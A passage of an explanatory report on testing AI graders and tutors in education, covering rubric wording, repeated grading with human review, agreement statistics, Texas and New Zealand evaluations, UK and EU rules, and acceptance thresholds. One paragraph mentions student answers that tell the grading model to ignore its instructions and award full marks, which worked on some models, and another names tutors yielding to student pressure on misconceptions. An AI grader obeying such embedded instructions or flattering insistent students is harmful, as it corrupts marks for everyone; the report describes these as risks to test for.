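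The wording of a single criterion can greatly affect marks. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals et al., 2026) describes a rubric that took off a point if a student didn't "explicitly" mention division by zero. GPT-4o often penalised students who had written that you can't divide by 0. After the researchers changed the rubric to accept answers that "somehow" made the point, the share of wrong marks on that question fell from 45% to 14%. The 14% figure comes from different models, which may explain part of the drop.

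Hajizada and colleagues used one model call to write a rubric from the teacher's solution and a second to loosen any criterion that requires the teacher's method. The teacher then edits the rubric before grading starts, which takes time for each assignment. The method works less well for open-ended questions because their possible faults are harder to list.

Marking each criterion separately also creates new kinds of error. An answer can meet each criterion and still contradict itself, so the rubric may need a criterion for contradictions. If two criteria overlap, a student can lose marks twice for one mistake.

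### The same conditions for every student

Each student's work should go into a new conversation, because work from earlier students in the same conversation can affect later marks. Hajizada and colleagues grade each student separately but keep two to four related questions from the same student together. If a student makes a mistake in the first question and then uses that wrong answer correctly in the next two, the grader can take off marks once instead of three times.

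The disadvantage is that the grader has no memory of its earlier decisions. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) notes that such a grader can't detect its own inconsistencies. If a teacher decides that a borderline answer deserves a mark, they have to add that decision to the rubric and have the grader re-mark the question for every student.

A school should also use a fixed, dated version of the model where the vendor offers one, because an update can change marks even if the model's name stays the same. Hajizada and colleagues' system stores the model, the time and an identifier for the exact rubric with every graded question, so the school can trace a disputed mark. Using a fixed version takes little effort, but it preserves the model's faults, and marks can still vary between runs. If the vendor withdraws the version, the school has to test the replacement.

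### Repeated grading and human review

A grader can mark the same answer several times and use the most common mark. Suppose that there are only two possible marks, that each run is right with probability p, and that the runs are independent. The chance that at least three of five runs are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If five independent runs are each right 80% of the time, a majority of them will give the right mark about 94% of the time. This is the sum of the probabilities that exactly three, four or five runs are right (0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328).

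But a grader can also be right 80% of the time because it always marks 80% of answers correctly and always marks the other 20% wrongly. Voting then changes nothing. If the grader is usually wrong about an answer, voting makes a correct mark even less likely. With p = 0.4, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

Bhandari and Pardos found that most errors recurred when a model graded the same solution again. Grading each solution ten times and taking a vote improved the three models' accuracy by only 0.05 to 1.3 percentage points. Voting raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 90.6% to 91.9%, but would have raised it to more than 99% if the model had had the same independent chance of error on every solution and every run. On one question, its accuracy stayed at 67% because it accepted 45% of the solutions, while the human graders had accepted only 17%.

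Like setting the temperature to zero, voting can widen a gap caused by wording. If the textbook-style answer to the spoon question gets 2 marks in 55% of runs and the everyday answer gets 2 in 45%, voting over enough runs will nearly always give the first student 2 and the second 1. Averaging the runs avoids this if the exam allows fractions of a mark. Otherwise, a close vote is a good reason to ask a teacher.

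SURE, a method developed by Korthals and colleagues, grades each answer 20 times, takes the most common mark and sends the answer to a person if fewer than 70% of the runs gave that mark. They tested it on the work of 46 students in a programming course for psychologists, with 130 questions across five assignments. They chose the 70% threshold using the first assignment and tested it on the other four. Four people also graded the work, though one of them graded only two assignments. The most common mark among these graders counted as correct.

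Using the pooled votes of three small OpenAI models, SURE marked an estimated 93% of answers correctly, compared with 91% to 95% for the individual human graders. In most cases, SURE cut human grading time by 26% to 58%. When the models voted without human review, at least one student's assignment grade was 3.2 points outside the range of the human grades on a 10-point scale. With review, the largest gap was 0.4 points.

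The individual models saved more time, often over 80%, partly because they repeated their errors so reliably that the threshold didn't catch them. Pooling helps because different models tend to make different errors, but it works badly without human review. When only GPT-5 voted, over seven runs, 78% of course grades fell within the human range. Human review raised this to 87%, and the process still saved 93% of the grading time. When the researchers added two weaker models to the vote, only 24% of grades were in range without review. Review raised this to 96% but reduced the time saving to about 40%.

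These results are probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers simulated the review. For each flagged answer, they picked one of the marks human graders had already given, and those same marks had determined which mark was correct. A new teacher would probably match the correct mark less often. The time savings also don't include the time needed to run the models. The basic idea has support from another subject. Deng and colleagues found that holding back science answers on which repeated gradings disagreed made the remaining marks more accurate.

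Repeated grading can be affordable. At the prices Hajizada and colleagues paid, 20 runs on one student's assignment would cost about $2.10 with GPT-4.1 and 45 cents with GPT-4.1-mini. Repeated runs show which marks are uncertain only if the runs can differ, so a school that sets the temperature to zero to make marks repeatable loses most of that information. Korthals and colleagues also tried shuffling the rubric, asking for strict or lenient graders and translating the instructions. None made marks more accurate, and translation made them less accurate. They also warn that some writing styles might trigger review more often than others, which a school can check by comparing the share of flagged answers across groups of students.

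### Matching the method to the fault

The best method depends on what a test has found.

| Fault | What to try first | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor misreads ambiguous questions | Restate the question and ask the student to confirm | The student agrees without understanding |
| Rephrasings lead to different course passages | Choose passages by topic label | The label is wrong |
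| The tutor makes slips in arithmetic | Calculate with a program | The model sets up the wrong calculation |
| The tutor gives conflicting answers from the same passages | Train on rephrasings, or use another model | Accuracy falls |
| Correct answers in everyday words lose marks | Use yes-or-no criteria that accept any wording | Contradictory answers earn marks |
| Marks depend on other students' work | Start a new conversation for each student | The grader treats similar borderline answers differently |
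| Marks change after a model update | Fix the model version | The old version's faults remain |
| Identical work gets different marks | Grade repeatedly and review close votes | Every run makes the same error |

To tell whether a method has worked, the school has to compare average accuracy before and after using it, because the conflict rate also falls when a tutor becomes consistently wrong. The tutor in the earlier example gave mixed answers on 12 of 100 concepts and had an average accuracy of 88%. If a change makes it answer all 12 correctly every time, the conflict rate drops from 12% to zero and average accuracy rises to 92%. The conflict rate also drops to zero if the change makes it answer all 12 wrongly every time, but average accuracy falls to 80%. Strict accuracy doesn't reveal the harm in this second case, because it stays at 80%.

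Human review can also miss consistent errors. Korthals and colleagues found that wrong marks often had unanimous or nearly unanimous votes, so teachers need to check a random sample of marks with such votes as well as the ones the system flags.

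## What existing standards, laws and benchmarks check

Vendors usually offer schools and exam bodies a figure for agreement with human marks as evidence that a grader works.

### Agreement with human marks

The most common figure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which compares two sets of marks for the same answers:

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

O is the number of answers that got mark i from the teacher and mark j from the grader. E is the number we would expect if we shuffled the grader's marks at random among the answers. Squaring the difference makes a two-mark disagreement count four times as much as a one-mark disagreement. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

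Suppose a teacher and a grader both mark 100 answers to the spoon question out of 2.

| | Grader gives 0 | Grader gives 1 | Grader gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher gives 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher gives 1 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Teacher gives 2 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

They disagree on 20 answers by one mark each, so the upper sum is 20. With shuffled marks, we would expect 42 disagreements of one mark and 20 of two marks, so the lower sum is 42 + 20 × 4 = 122. The QWK is 1 − 20/122, or 0.84.

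The usual thresholds come from a 2012 paper by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. QWK between the grader and human markers should be at least 0.70, and no more than 0.10 below the QWK between two human markers. The standardized mean difference (SMD), which is the difference between the grader's and the human markers' average marks divided by the standard deviation of the marks, should be between −0.15 and 0.15. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) explains the 0.70 threshold. A correlation of 0.70 means that the scoring model accounts for about half of the variation in marks (0.70² = 0.49), and the rest is error.

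The grader in the example passes easily. Its QWK is 0.84, and both average marks are 1.3, so the SMD is zero. If the QWK between two teachers is 0.90, the drop is only 0.06.

But suppose that all 10 answers that lost a mark explained the physics in everyday words, and all 10 that gained one used the word "conductor" without explaining it. If 20 of the 50 full-mark answers were in everyday words, half of those students lost a mark, while nobody who gave the same explanation in textbook language did. The two kinds of error cancel out in the average, and QWK counts them as 20 small disagreements. The thresholds can't show that wording caused the errors, because each answer appears in only one wording. Sorting the same 100 answers by vocabulary or testing with a wording set would expose the problem, but a grader can pass without either check.

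High agreement can also hide poor accuracy. Casabianca and colleagues examined another measure, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE):

PRMSE = 1 − (the grader's average squared error) / (the average squared error from giving everyone the mean mark)

Error here means a mark's distance from the answer's true score, which is the average mark many human markers would give it. The researchers had seen one question with a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, both well within the limits, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. On that question, the grader's error was only a quarter lower than if it had given every student the same mark.

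If we treat the teacher's marks in the spoon example as true scores, the PRMSE is 1 − 0.20/0.61, or 0.67. That is lower than 0.84, but it still doesn't show that vocabulary caused the errors. PRMSE requires two human marks for some of the answers, and it has no widely accepted threshold.

### Extra evidence for generative AI

Agreement is only part of the evidence that testing experts want for an LLM grader. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) compares the evidence an exam body should collect for human markers, older scoring engines and generative AI. Generative AI needs more evidence than the older engines, partly because nobody can trace its marks back to features that experts chose to match the rubric.

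An exam body should record why it chose the model, the exact wording of the instructions, and what happened when it tried other instructions. Experts should read a sample of answers at every mark level, along with the model's stated reasons. They should also read unusual answers, including ones in which a student tells the model to ignore its instructions and award full marks. In tests, this trick worked on some models but not others.

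The exam body should also have the model re-mark the same answers over time, decide how much variation is acceptable, and check that no group of students suffers more from it than others. Using the same answers each exam season allows the exam body to distinguish a change in the model from a change in the students. In the researchers' own tests with the temperature at zero, a fine-tuned Llama model was perfectly consistent, but GPT-4 wasn't.

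They then tried to assemble the evidence for GPT-4, now an old model, using essays from three US-run tests. The table shows how closely GPT-4 and e-rater agreed with human marks, measured by QWK. E-rater is an older engine that measures features such as grammar and organisation.

| Test | GPT-4 | e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| GRE (graduate admissions) | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Praxis Core (teacher candidates) | 0.67 | 0.84 |
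| TOEFL (English as a foreign language) | 0.55 | 0.60 |

GPT-4 reached 0.70 only on the GRE. On the GRE and Praxis, it also tended to score weak essays one mark too high and the best essays one mark too low, a pattern that might not show up in a comparison of averages.

GPT-4 did better in another comparison, which used 123 TOEFL essays with two human marks each. Its marks correlated with the second marker's at 0.79, while the two people's marks correlated at 0.70. The researchers point out that this doesn't show that the marks agreed for the right reasons. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to report GPT-4's marks without combining them with e-rater's or a person's, partly because they still lacked evidence on repeatability and on fairness to different language and ethnic groups.

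Their list covers the wording of the instructions in some detail but doesn't include rewording the students' answers. The nearest item is saliency analysis, which estimates how much each word in an answer influenced the mark. If "conductor" strongly influenced the spoon marks, an expert could suspect a vocabulary effect and test for it. However, Joanna Williamson warns in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exam regulator, that such methods can produce misleading explanations.

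### How Texas evaluated its engine

Texas applied the customary thresholds to a very large test. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers nearly 9.7 million answers to 16 short-answer questions and 8 essay questions. Cambium Assessment's engine is trained on human marks and combines measures of writing quality, such as spelling and sentence variety, with features related to meaning.

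The engine alone assigned about 72% of the final marks. People assigned the other 28%, which included marks for a random 10% sample, answers the engine classed as unusual, and the tenth of answers where its confidence was lowest.

For short answers, Texas compared the engine's agreement with human marks to the agreement between two human markers. The engine's quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) could be at most 0.10 lower, and its share of identical marks at most 5.25 percentage points lower. The standardized mean difference (SMD) also had to be within 0.15. The relative thresholds are easier to meet the more human markers disagree. On one fourth-grade question, two human markers reached a QWK of only 0.68, so the engine needed 0.58, and it reached 0.74. Essays had to reach a fixed QWK of 0.70, because their final marks add two readings together and have no direct human comparison.

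All 24 questions passed on the random sample. For short answers, the engine's average quadratic weighted kappa (QWK, a measure of agreement) with human marks was 0.86, compared with 0.82 between two human markers.

The engine gave the same mark as a human marker to 72.5% of the low-confidence short answers, compared with 87.1% in the random sample, so sending low-confidence answers to people was sensible. But the confidence measure uses patterns in the engine's own output to estimate whether the engine will match a human marker. If the engine gives a certain wording too low a mark with high confidence, most answers worded that way will never reach a person.

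Texas also has a check that depends directly on wording. The engine flags an answer if too large a share of its words did not appear in the training answers. On one third-grade question, it flagged 12,618 answers. Human markers gave about 99% of them zero, so most probably contained little worth marking. The other 1% or so, on the order of 100 answers, earned at least one mark.

The agency raises the possibility of no longer sending these answers to people. Under its current rules, a flagged answer automatically gets zero if the flag doesn't lead to human marking. If Texas stopped sending these answers to people but kept that rule, those third-graders would get zero for using words or spellings the engine hadn't seen.

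The agency also repeated its analysis for boys and girls, for Black, Latino and White students, for students from low-income families and for "emergent bilingual" students, who are still learning English. Nearly all the results passed, but one of the eight two-point questions missed the target for identical marks among boys and among emergent bilingual students.

These checks are useful, but they compare the engine's marks with human marks on the answers each group happened to write. If human markers also undervalue a group's way of writing, the engine can match their marks and pass.

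### How New Zealand evaluated its model

New Zealand's evaluation focused on students near the pass mark. Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026), in *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*, examined a model that the country's qualifications authority built for its literacy writing test. A commercial system did the live marking in 2025, and the authority's model helped check the marks.

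The reviewers compared the model with human markers on 37,469 essays from one round of the test. Each essay had separate marks from 1 to 4 for accuracy, content, language and structure. The average QWK between the model and the human markers was 0.717, while other research has found roughly 0.6 between two human markers. The model gave the same mark as the human marker about 80% of the time and was almost never more than one mark away.

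Some individual results were weaker than the average. Across four writing tasks with four criteria each, QWK was below 0.70 in seven of the 16 combinations. In four of them, the average marks differed by more than 0.15 standard deviations. The worst result was for content on one task, with a QWK of 0.62 and a gap of 0.45 standard deviations, with the model giving the lower marks.

Dong and colleagues didn't apply the usual thresholds to each combination. They explain that essays near the pass mark are similar in quality, which lowers QWK even if the model makes no more errors on them than on other essays. This is a fair point about QWK, but a wrong mark also matters most for students near the pass mark. The reviewers judged the model's marking good enough for wider use, provided that people check borderline and low-confidence essays.

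The model's marks for content, language and structure were more closely correlated with one another (0.81 to 0.83) than human markers' were (0.53 to 0.60). The reviewers take this as a sign that the model has learned the same broad pattern as people, but it could also mean that awkward language lowers the model's mark for content. The difference alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because human marks contain more random error, which weakens correlations. Rewriting some essays in clumsier language without changing their ideas would test this, since the content marks should stay the same.

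Rounding can magnify a small effect of wording. The model produces marks with two decimal places, so a change from 2.51 to 2.49 lowers a student's rounded mark from 3 to 2. By default, the programming languages Python and R round 2.5 down to 2 but 3.5 up to 4, and the reviewers recommend a consistent rule.

The study found no evidence of bias by gender, ethnicity or socioeconomic background. The model's average marks differed from human markers' averages by less than 0.1 in every group, although agreement between them, measured by QWK, was higher for boys (0.74) than for girls (0.67). As in Texas, a model that copies human marks will also copy any unfairness in them.

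Neither evaluation had the system mark the same answer twice or mark a reworded version of it. The lack of a rewording test is the larger gap, because repeat marking matters less for these systems than for a chatbot. According to Joanna Williamson's paper, traditional engines and neural networks trained only on human-marked answers always give the same output for the same answer, but LLMs may not, with or without fine-tuning.

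### Tutoring benchmarks

Benchmarks for AI tutors mostly measure the quality of a reply to one version of a student's message. TutorBench (2025), from Scale AI, contains 1,490 situations from high-school and advanced courses. In each, the tutor has to explain something, comment on the student's work or give a hint, and a judge model checks the reply against criteria that experts wrote for that situation.

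MathTutorBench (2025) tests whether a model can solve maths problems, find and correct students' mistakes, and reply as a teacher would. Its developers scored the replies with a model they trained to distinguish expert teachers' replies from novices'. SafeTutors (2026) checks single replies and longer conversations for behaviour that harms learning, such as giving away answers or reinforcing misconceptions.

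These benchmarks' scores combine results from different situations rather than different wordings of the same situation, so they can't be used to calculate a conflict rate. EduFrameTrap, described earlier, comes closer to measuring one, but its versions of each misconception differ in more than wording.

A school with some technical help could adapt TutorBench's approach by using the same criteria for every rephrasing in a wording set.

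### England's rules for products and exams

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, updated on 19 January 2026, sets out product safety standards for AI in schools and colleges in England. The standards cover AI tutors and marking tools. The department expects suppliers to test with a "diverse and realistic range of potential users and use cases" and to test new versions before release. The department also says a product "should consistently perform as intended".

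A supplier could reasonably read this as a call to test rephrased questions, but the department sets no number of wordings and no acceptable error rate. It is more specific about filters for harmful content, which must work in several languages and handle common misspellings and abbreviations. The section on testing has no similar requirement for misspelled questions about schoolwork.

Two other expectations are relevant to rephrasing. By default, a tutor shouldn't give a full solution until the student has made a genuine attempt. A tutor would therefore fall short if it gave a hint for one wording of a question but the solution straight away for another. Suppliers must also support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence", so a school has good grounds to ask for results on rephrased questions.

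Exam rules deal more with who gives the mark than with how to test a grader. Ofqual (2024), which regulates qualifications in England, does not allow AI to be the only marker of a student's work. Its rules require human judgement, and it was also concerned about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* quotes the definition behind this rule, in which an assessor is "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". AI can still help check human marks. The policy doesn't treat a computer program as AI if it only applies marking rules that experts have fixed in advance.

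According to Joanna Williamson, Ofqual's general conditions require assessors to understand the criteria and apply them accurately and consistently. A grader that gives less credit to answers in everyday words would arguably break this condition if the criteria concern only physics, but the condition doesn't specify a test.

Her paper also argues that agreement with human marks isn't enough. An exam body should collect evidence for each qualification, including its question types and its students, and it needs more evidence the more the AI influences the final result. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) presents the paper as an overview meant to stimulate debate, so these proposals are not new rules.

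Ofqual updated its AI policy on 16 July 2026. The new version puts more emphasis on innovation and economic growth, alongside fairness, validity, security and public confidence. It covers both exam bodies' use of AI and the effect of students' use on assessment. The bar on AI as sole marker appears to stand, since Ofqual says "our regulatory approach remains the same" in the announcement, reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. The e-Assessment Association, a trade body, argues in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* that the remaining task is to build the evidence, governance and confidence to use AI at scale.

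### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act legally requires some educational systems to be accurate and robust. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is to evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results are used to steer a student's learning. This clearly includes automated exam graders. The duties for high-risk systems of this kind were due to apply from August 2026 but have been postponed to 2 December 2027.

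Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently in both respects throughout its life. In the instructions for use, the provider must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise when it interacts with people.

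There is a good argument that the duty covers rephrasing, because students interacting with a system will obviously word things differently. But the article doesn't mention rephrasing or set a figure. A provider could report a QWK of 0.84, as in the spoon example, and claim to have met the duty on accuracy. The buyer would have to ask for a separate test to learn how the system handles rewording.

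A tutor that tests students and uses their results to choose the next lesson probably falls in the high-risk category, while one that only explains concepts when asked probably doesn't, because it doesn't evaluate what the student has learned. Many products fall between these two. A tutor that flags a step as wrong is judging the student's work, but it may not record the result or use it for anything else.

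The Act also has an exception for systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. A vendor might claim this exception for a grader that suggests marks to a teacher. But it doesn't apply if the system profiles people, which in EU law includes automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's performance. A vendor would therefore find it hard to claim the exception for a grader that stores marks under students' names.

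### What each document covers

The table shows what each document measures, recommends or requires. "Rewording" means submitting the same question or answer in different words.

| Document | Accuracy | Repeatability | Rewording | Group differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds from 2012 | Agreement with human marks | No | No | Only if applied to each group |
| Casabianca and colleagues on generative AI | Agreement and expert review | Yes, over time | No | Yes |
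| Texas Education Agency | Agreement with human marks | No | No | Yes |
| Dong and colleagues | Agreement with human marks | No | No | Yes |
| TutorBench, MathTutorBench and SafeTutors | Quality or safety of replies | No | No | No |
| Department for Education | General expectation, no figure | General expectation, no figure | Only spelling and abbreviations in harmful content | Testing with diverse users |
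| Ofqual policy of 2024 | No test set | No test set | No | No test set |
| Joanna Williamson | Evidence beyond agreement | Compares types of system | No | Recommends checks |
| EU AI Act | Provider must state it | General duty of consistency | Not mentioned | Providers must check data for bias |

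## Setting acceptance levels and checking them after release

Existing standards and laws don't specify how often an AI tutor or automated grader may fail when students rephrase. A school system or exam body has to set that limit itself, but it can borrow much of the procedure from testing organisations. In *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, a guide from the US testing organisation ETS, McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2021) say that no single threshold suits every test and that high-stakes tests will usually need stricter ones. They also recommend comparing groups of students, having people mark a sample of the automated system's work, retesting after software changes and recording versions. These steps in the procedure below are published practice, but the numerical levels and the use of wording sets to test them are proposals.

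Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis (2025), in *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System*, compared an exam body's automated marks with human marks for 2,394 people taking an English test. They expected the two sets of total marks to correlate above 0.80 and fewer than 10% of totals to differ by more than the exam body's quality limit. The correlation was 0.87, and about 1.5% differed by that much. The system could have produced six times as many large differences and still passed, so the 10% level was too loose to be much of a test. Neither level would reveal that the system never gave more than 28 marks out of 32, while human markers gave up to 32.

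### Levels for three uses

The table lists proposed levels for a test with 300 concepts (for a tutor) or 300 student answers (for a grader), each worded five ways. The body should set the levels before it sees any results.

| | Practice help | Marks a teacher reviews | Marks that decide something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate to rule out | 10% or more | 5% or more | 1% or more |
| Failures allowed in 300 | 21 | 8 | 0 |
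| Strict accuracy: a failure is | a wrong reply to any wording | a wrong mark for any wording | a wrong final mark for any wording |
| Repeat grading: a failure is | a different verdict in any of three runs | a different mark in any of five runs, unless the system flags it | a different final mark in any of five runs |
| Reworded answers: a failure is | a change in the verdict or the amount of help | a change in the mark | a change in the final mark |
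| Pressure to agree: a failure is | support for a misconception after the student insists | a higher mark because the answer says "my teacher agrees" | the same, after any human review |
| Student groups | a gap of 5 points or more ruled out | each group meets the level | each group meets the level |

A test of strict accuracy should use only answers that two teachers independently gave the same mark. The check on reworded answers can also include answers on which teachers disagree, because even a debatable mark shouldn't depend on the student's choice of words. Essays need a looser definition of inconsistency, such as a change in mark larger than the usual difference between two human markers.

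Practice help has the loosest level because the student can try again and no grade depends on the reply. It shouldn't be much looser than 10%, since students rarely notice a tutor's mistakes. The tester should also report average accuracy, because a tutor that fails on 7% of concepts would answer only 1.4% of questions wrongly if each failure affected one wording in five, but 7% if it affected all five. Both models in Kasneci and Kasneci's test of pressure to agree failed about 14% of the time, so neither would have met even the 10% level.

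Published rules make teachers responsible for the marks they review. NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback* tells assessors to read every submission in full and tells schools and colleges to inform learners about their use of AI. City & Guilds, another awarding body, holds assessors fully accountable for marks they give with AI tools. But teachers tend to let harsh AI marks stand, so the automated grader has to meet the 5% level without relying on their corrections. Joanna Williamson notes that a reviewer who sees the AI's mark may anchor on it, and that marking in parallel avoids this. A teacher could mark every tenth answer before seeing the AI's mark.

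When marks decide a grade or a diploma, the acceptance level should apply to the whole process, including human review. This makes a 1% failure rate more realistic, because an automated grader can pass by sending doubtful answers to people. In the test, the reviewers have to work at the same speed and with the same information as in a real exam season. Even at a 1% failure rate, 100 students in a cohort of 10,000 could get a wrong result, so the process also needs appeals.

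Bias is another reason, besides the stakes, to be strict about wording. Williamson cites Paul Newton's observation that the public tolerates random marking errors better than bias. A penalty for everyday language affects the same students every time, so an exam body shouldn't excuse it just because chance variation moves marks by a similar amount.

McCaffrey and colleagues see thresholds as checkpoints in a wider judgement, not as automatic pass-or-fail rules. That is sensible when a faulty rephrasing caused the failure. But an exam body close to its deadline will be tempted to explain away real failures too, so it should decide in advance which reasons it will accept for discarding a test item.

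### How many concepts to test

If the true failure rate is p and the tester picks n concepts independently, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no failures in 30 concepts, the tester can rule out a failure rate above about 10%. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 60 concepts, and ruling out one above 1% takes about 300.

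If x concepts fail, the upper limit is the value of p at which x or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n,k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05

If a grader fails on 6 of 300 answers, its observed failure rate is 2%, but the true rate could be as high as 3.9%. That is good enough for marks that a teacher reviews, but not for marks that decide an outcome for the student.

| Failures in 300 | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
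|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 8 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| 12 | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| 21 | 7.0% | 9.9% |

Extra wordings of one concept don't count as extra concepts. If a vendor tests 60 concepts in five wordings each and none of the 300 replies fails, the upper limit on the share of faulty concepts is 5%, not 1%, because the replies aren't independent. A tutor that misunderstands division by fractions will probably fail on several wordings of the same question. Additional wordings test each concept more thoroughly but give no information about concepts the vendor left out.

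The arithmetic also works only if the tester draws the concepts at random from the whole course, so it doesn't apply to a list the vendor chose. If a course has only 120 concepts, the school can test them all, leaving only the uncertainty from untried wordings and chance. For a grader, the tester should include every exam question and draw students' answers at random for each one. Testing 300 answers to a single question would teach the tester little about how the grader marks the others.

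Smaller tests are possible, but they reject more good systems. A tutor also meets the 10% level if it fails on at most 2 of 61 concepts. But a tutor with a true failure rate of 5% has only a 41% chance of passing this test, compared with about 95% for the test that allows 21 failures in 300. A supplier confident in its product therefore has reason to prefer the larger test.

### Comparing two groups of students

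Suppose a grader fails on 6 of 300 answers in standard English and 12 of 300 answers by students who are still learning English. The failure rates are 2% and 4%. The 95% range for the gap is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = 2 ± 2.7 points

or from −0.7 to 4.7 points. Because the range includes zero, a vendor could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference", although the learners' failure rate might be almost 5 points higher.

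Requiring each group to meet the level separately avoids this problem. For marks that a teacher reviews, the limit is 8 failures in 300, so the grader passes for the first group and fails for the second. The vendor must fix the fault or collect more evidence. Measuring the gap in failure rates precisely takes much more data. If both groups had a true failure rate of 2%, the tester would need about 1,500 answers from each to estimate the gap to within one percentage point.

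Some cases need judgement as well as statistics. In an example from McCaffrey and colleagues, a testing programme found that automated and human marks differed by 0.12 and 0.145 standard deviations for particular groups of students. Both differences would be within the usual limit of 0.15 for a whole test. The programme accepted the smaller one because the group was small and a review of the question found no substantive fairness problem. It rejected the question with the larger difference because the wording was potentially troublesome, the group was large and many students' reported scores were substantially affected. An exam body should likewise have teachers read the failed answers, especially for groups too small to provide 300.

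### Retesting at every change

The school or exam body should keep its test set private and run it before release, then again whenever the model, the instructions or the rubric changes. A tutor that searches course material also needs retesting when that material changes. McCaffrey and colleagues recommend automatic testing after any significant change to a scoring program's code. Casabianca and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model for one task may make it worse at another, so a grader tuned for one type of question needs retesting before it marks a different type.

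Williamson cites a finding that suppliers may change a model "without warning or notice", so running the checks every month is worthwhile even if nothing seems to have changed.

The tester should compare results item by item. Suppose a grader failed on 6 of 300 answers before an update. After the update, it passes on 3 of those and fails on 7 new ones, making 10 failures. If the update had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would occur about a third of the time. This is weak evidence that the grader has got worse, but 10 failures is over the limit of 8, so the school should keep the old version until it has looked into the new failures.

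An automated grader that did well on last year's exam may not do well on new questions. Williamson describes a proposal by Schneider and colleagues to check automated marking separately for each exam, with people marking a sample of the new answers before the grader's marks count. Schneider and colleagues admit that this removes much of the time saving, but it is hard to see a safe alternative for a high-stakes exam.

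Re-marking old answers can reveal slower changes. In one of McCaffrey and colleagues' case studies, each year human markers re-marked 2,000 answers from the previous three years, mixed in with new ones so that the markers couldn't tell which were old. If the average new mark for answers at any score level moved by more than 0.25, staff looked for the cause. The same method works for an automated grader and could include reworded versions of the old answers.

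### Checking live conversations and marks

A private test can't cover everything students will write, so teachers should read a random sample of tutor conversations, with names removed, and record wrong answers, conflicting answers and solutions given too early. If 1% of conversations contain a serious error, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

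A random sample will include few conversations from small groups. If a tenth of students write in a dialect, about 30 of the 300 conversations will be theirs, which is enough to rule out only a failure rate above 10%. The school can read extra conversations from such groups, as well as ones where a student repeats a question or disputes an answer. It should report these separately, because including them would distort the overall error rate.

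People should review answers that get different marks when the automated grader is run repeatedly, as in the SURE method, and papers near a grade boundary. The e-Assessment Association describes a project in which automated marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, low-confidence answers went to people, and an audit trail covered every decision.

The variation in marks between runs can determine the width of the review band around a pass line. If marks follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a student who deserves exactly the pass mark has a 1% chance of scoring more than 2.33σ below it. In the Belgian geometry exam, σ was about 0.8 marks, so a band of about two marks on either side would catch nearly all such students. Real marks had more large jumps than a bell curve would produce, and a grader that consistently gives everyday language too few marks could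 put a student well outside the band. People should therefore also review a random sample from outside the band.

Williamson points out that sending only some answers to human markers risks unfairness, because the markers may apply slightly different criteria from the AI. She recommends monitoring whether the system picks the right answers to send to them and whether it treats groups of students fairly.

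When a person and the grader disagree, someone has to decide which mark counts. In a case study by McCaffrey and colleagues, a difference of more than one point led to a second human mark, and the final mark was the average of all three. Averaging works well for random errors, but if two people give an answer 4 marks and the grader gives it 2 because it lacks a textbook term, the student still gets only 3.3. Once reviewers have traced a low mark to wording, they should discard that mark.

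### Appeals and records

Ofqual believes public trust in exams depends on students being able to challenge a mark and get a review. Its head, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). He also said the current appeals system would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI were the primary marker.

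An AI grader's stated reasons may not reflect how it arrived at a mark, so when a student appeals, a person who hasn't seen the grader's mark or explanation should mark the work again. England requires a human reviewer, since the definition of an assessor quoted by Gateway Qualifications covers reviewing marks as well as giving them. Letting students argue with the grader in a chat would be a poor substitute because it would reward the most insistent students.

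Appeals should be free or cheap, so that cost doesn't keep students from using them. The exam body can treat successful appeals as a warning sign, but it can't use them to measure the error rate, because students seldom appeal against a mark that is too high.

For every mark, the exam body should record:

- the answer exactly as the grader received it, after any scanning or handwriting recognition
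- the version of the model, its settings, the instructions and the rubric
- the mark from each run, and any change a person made

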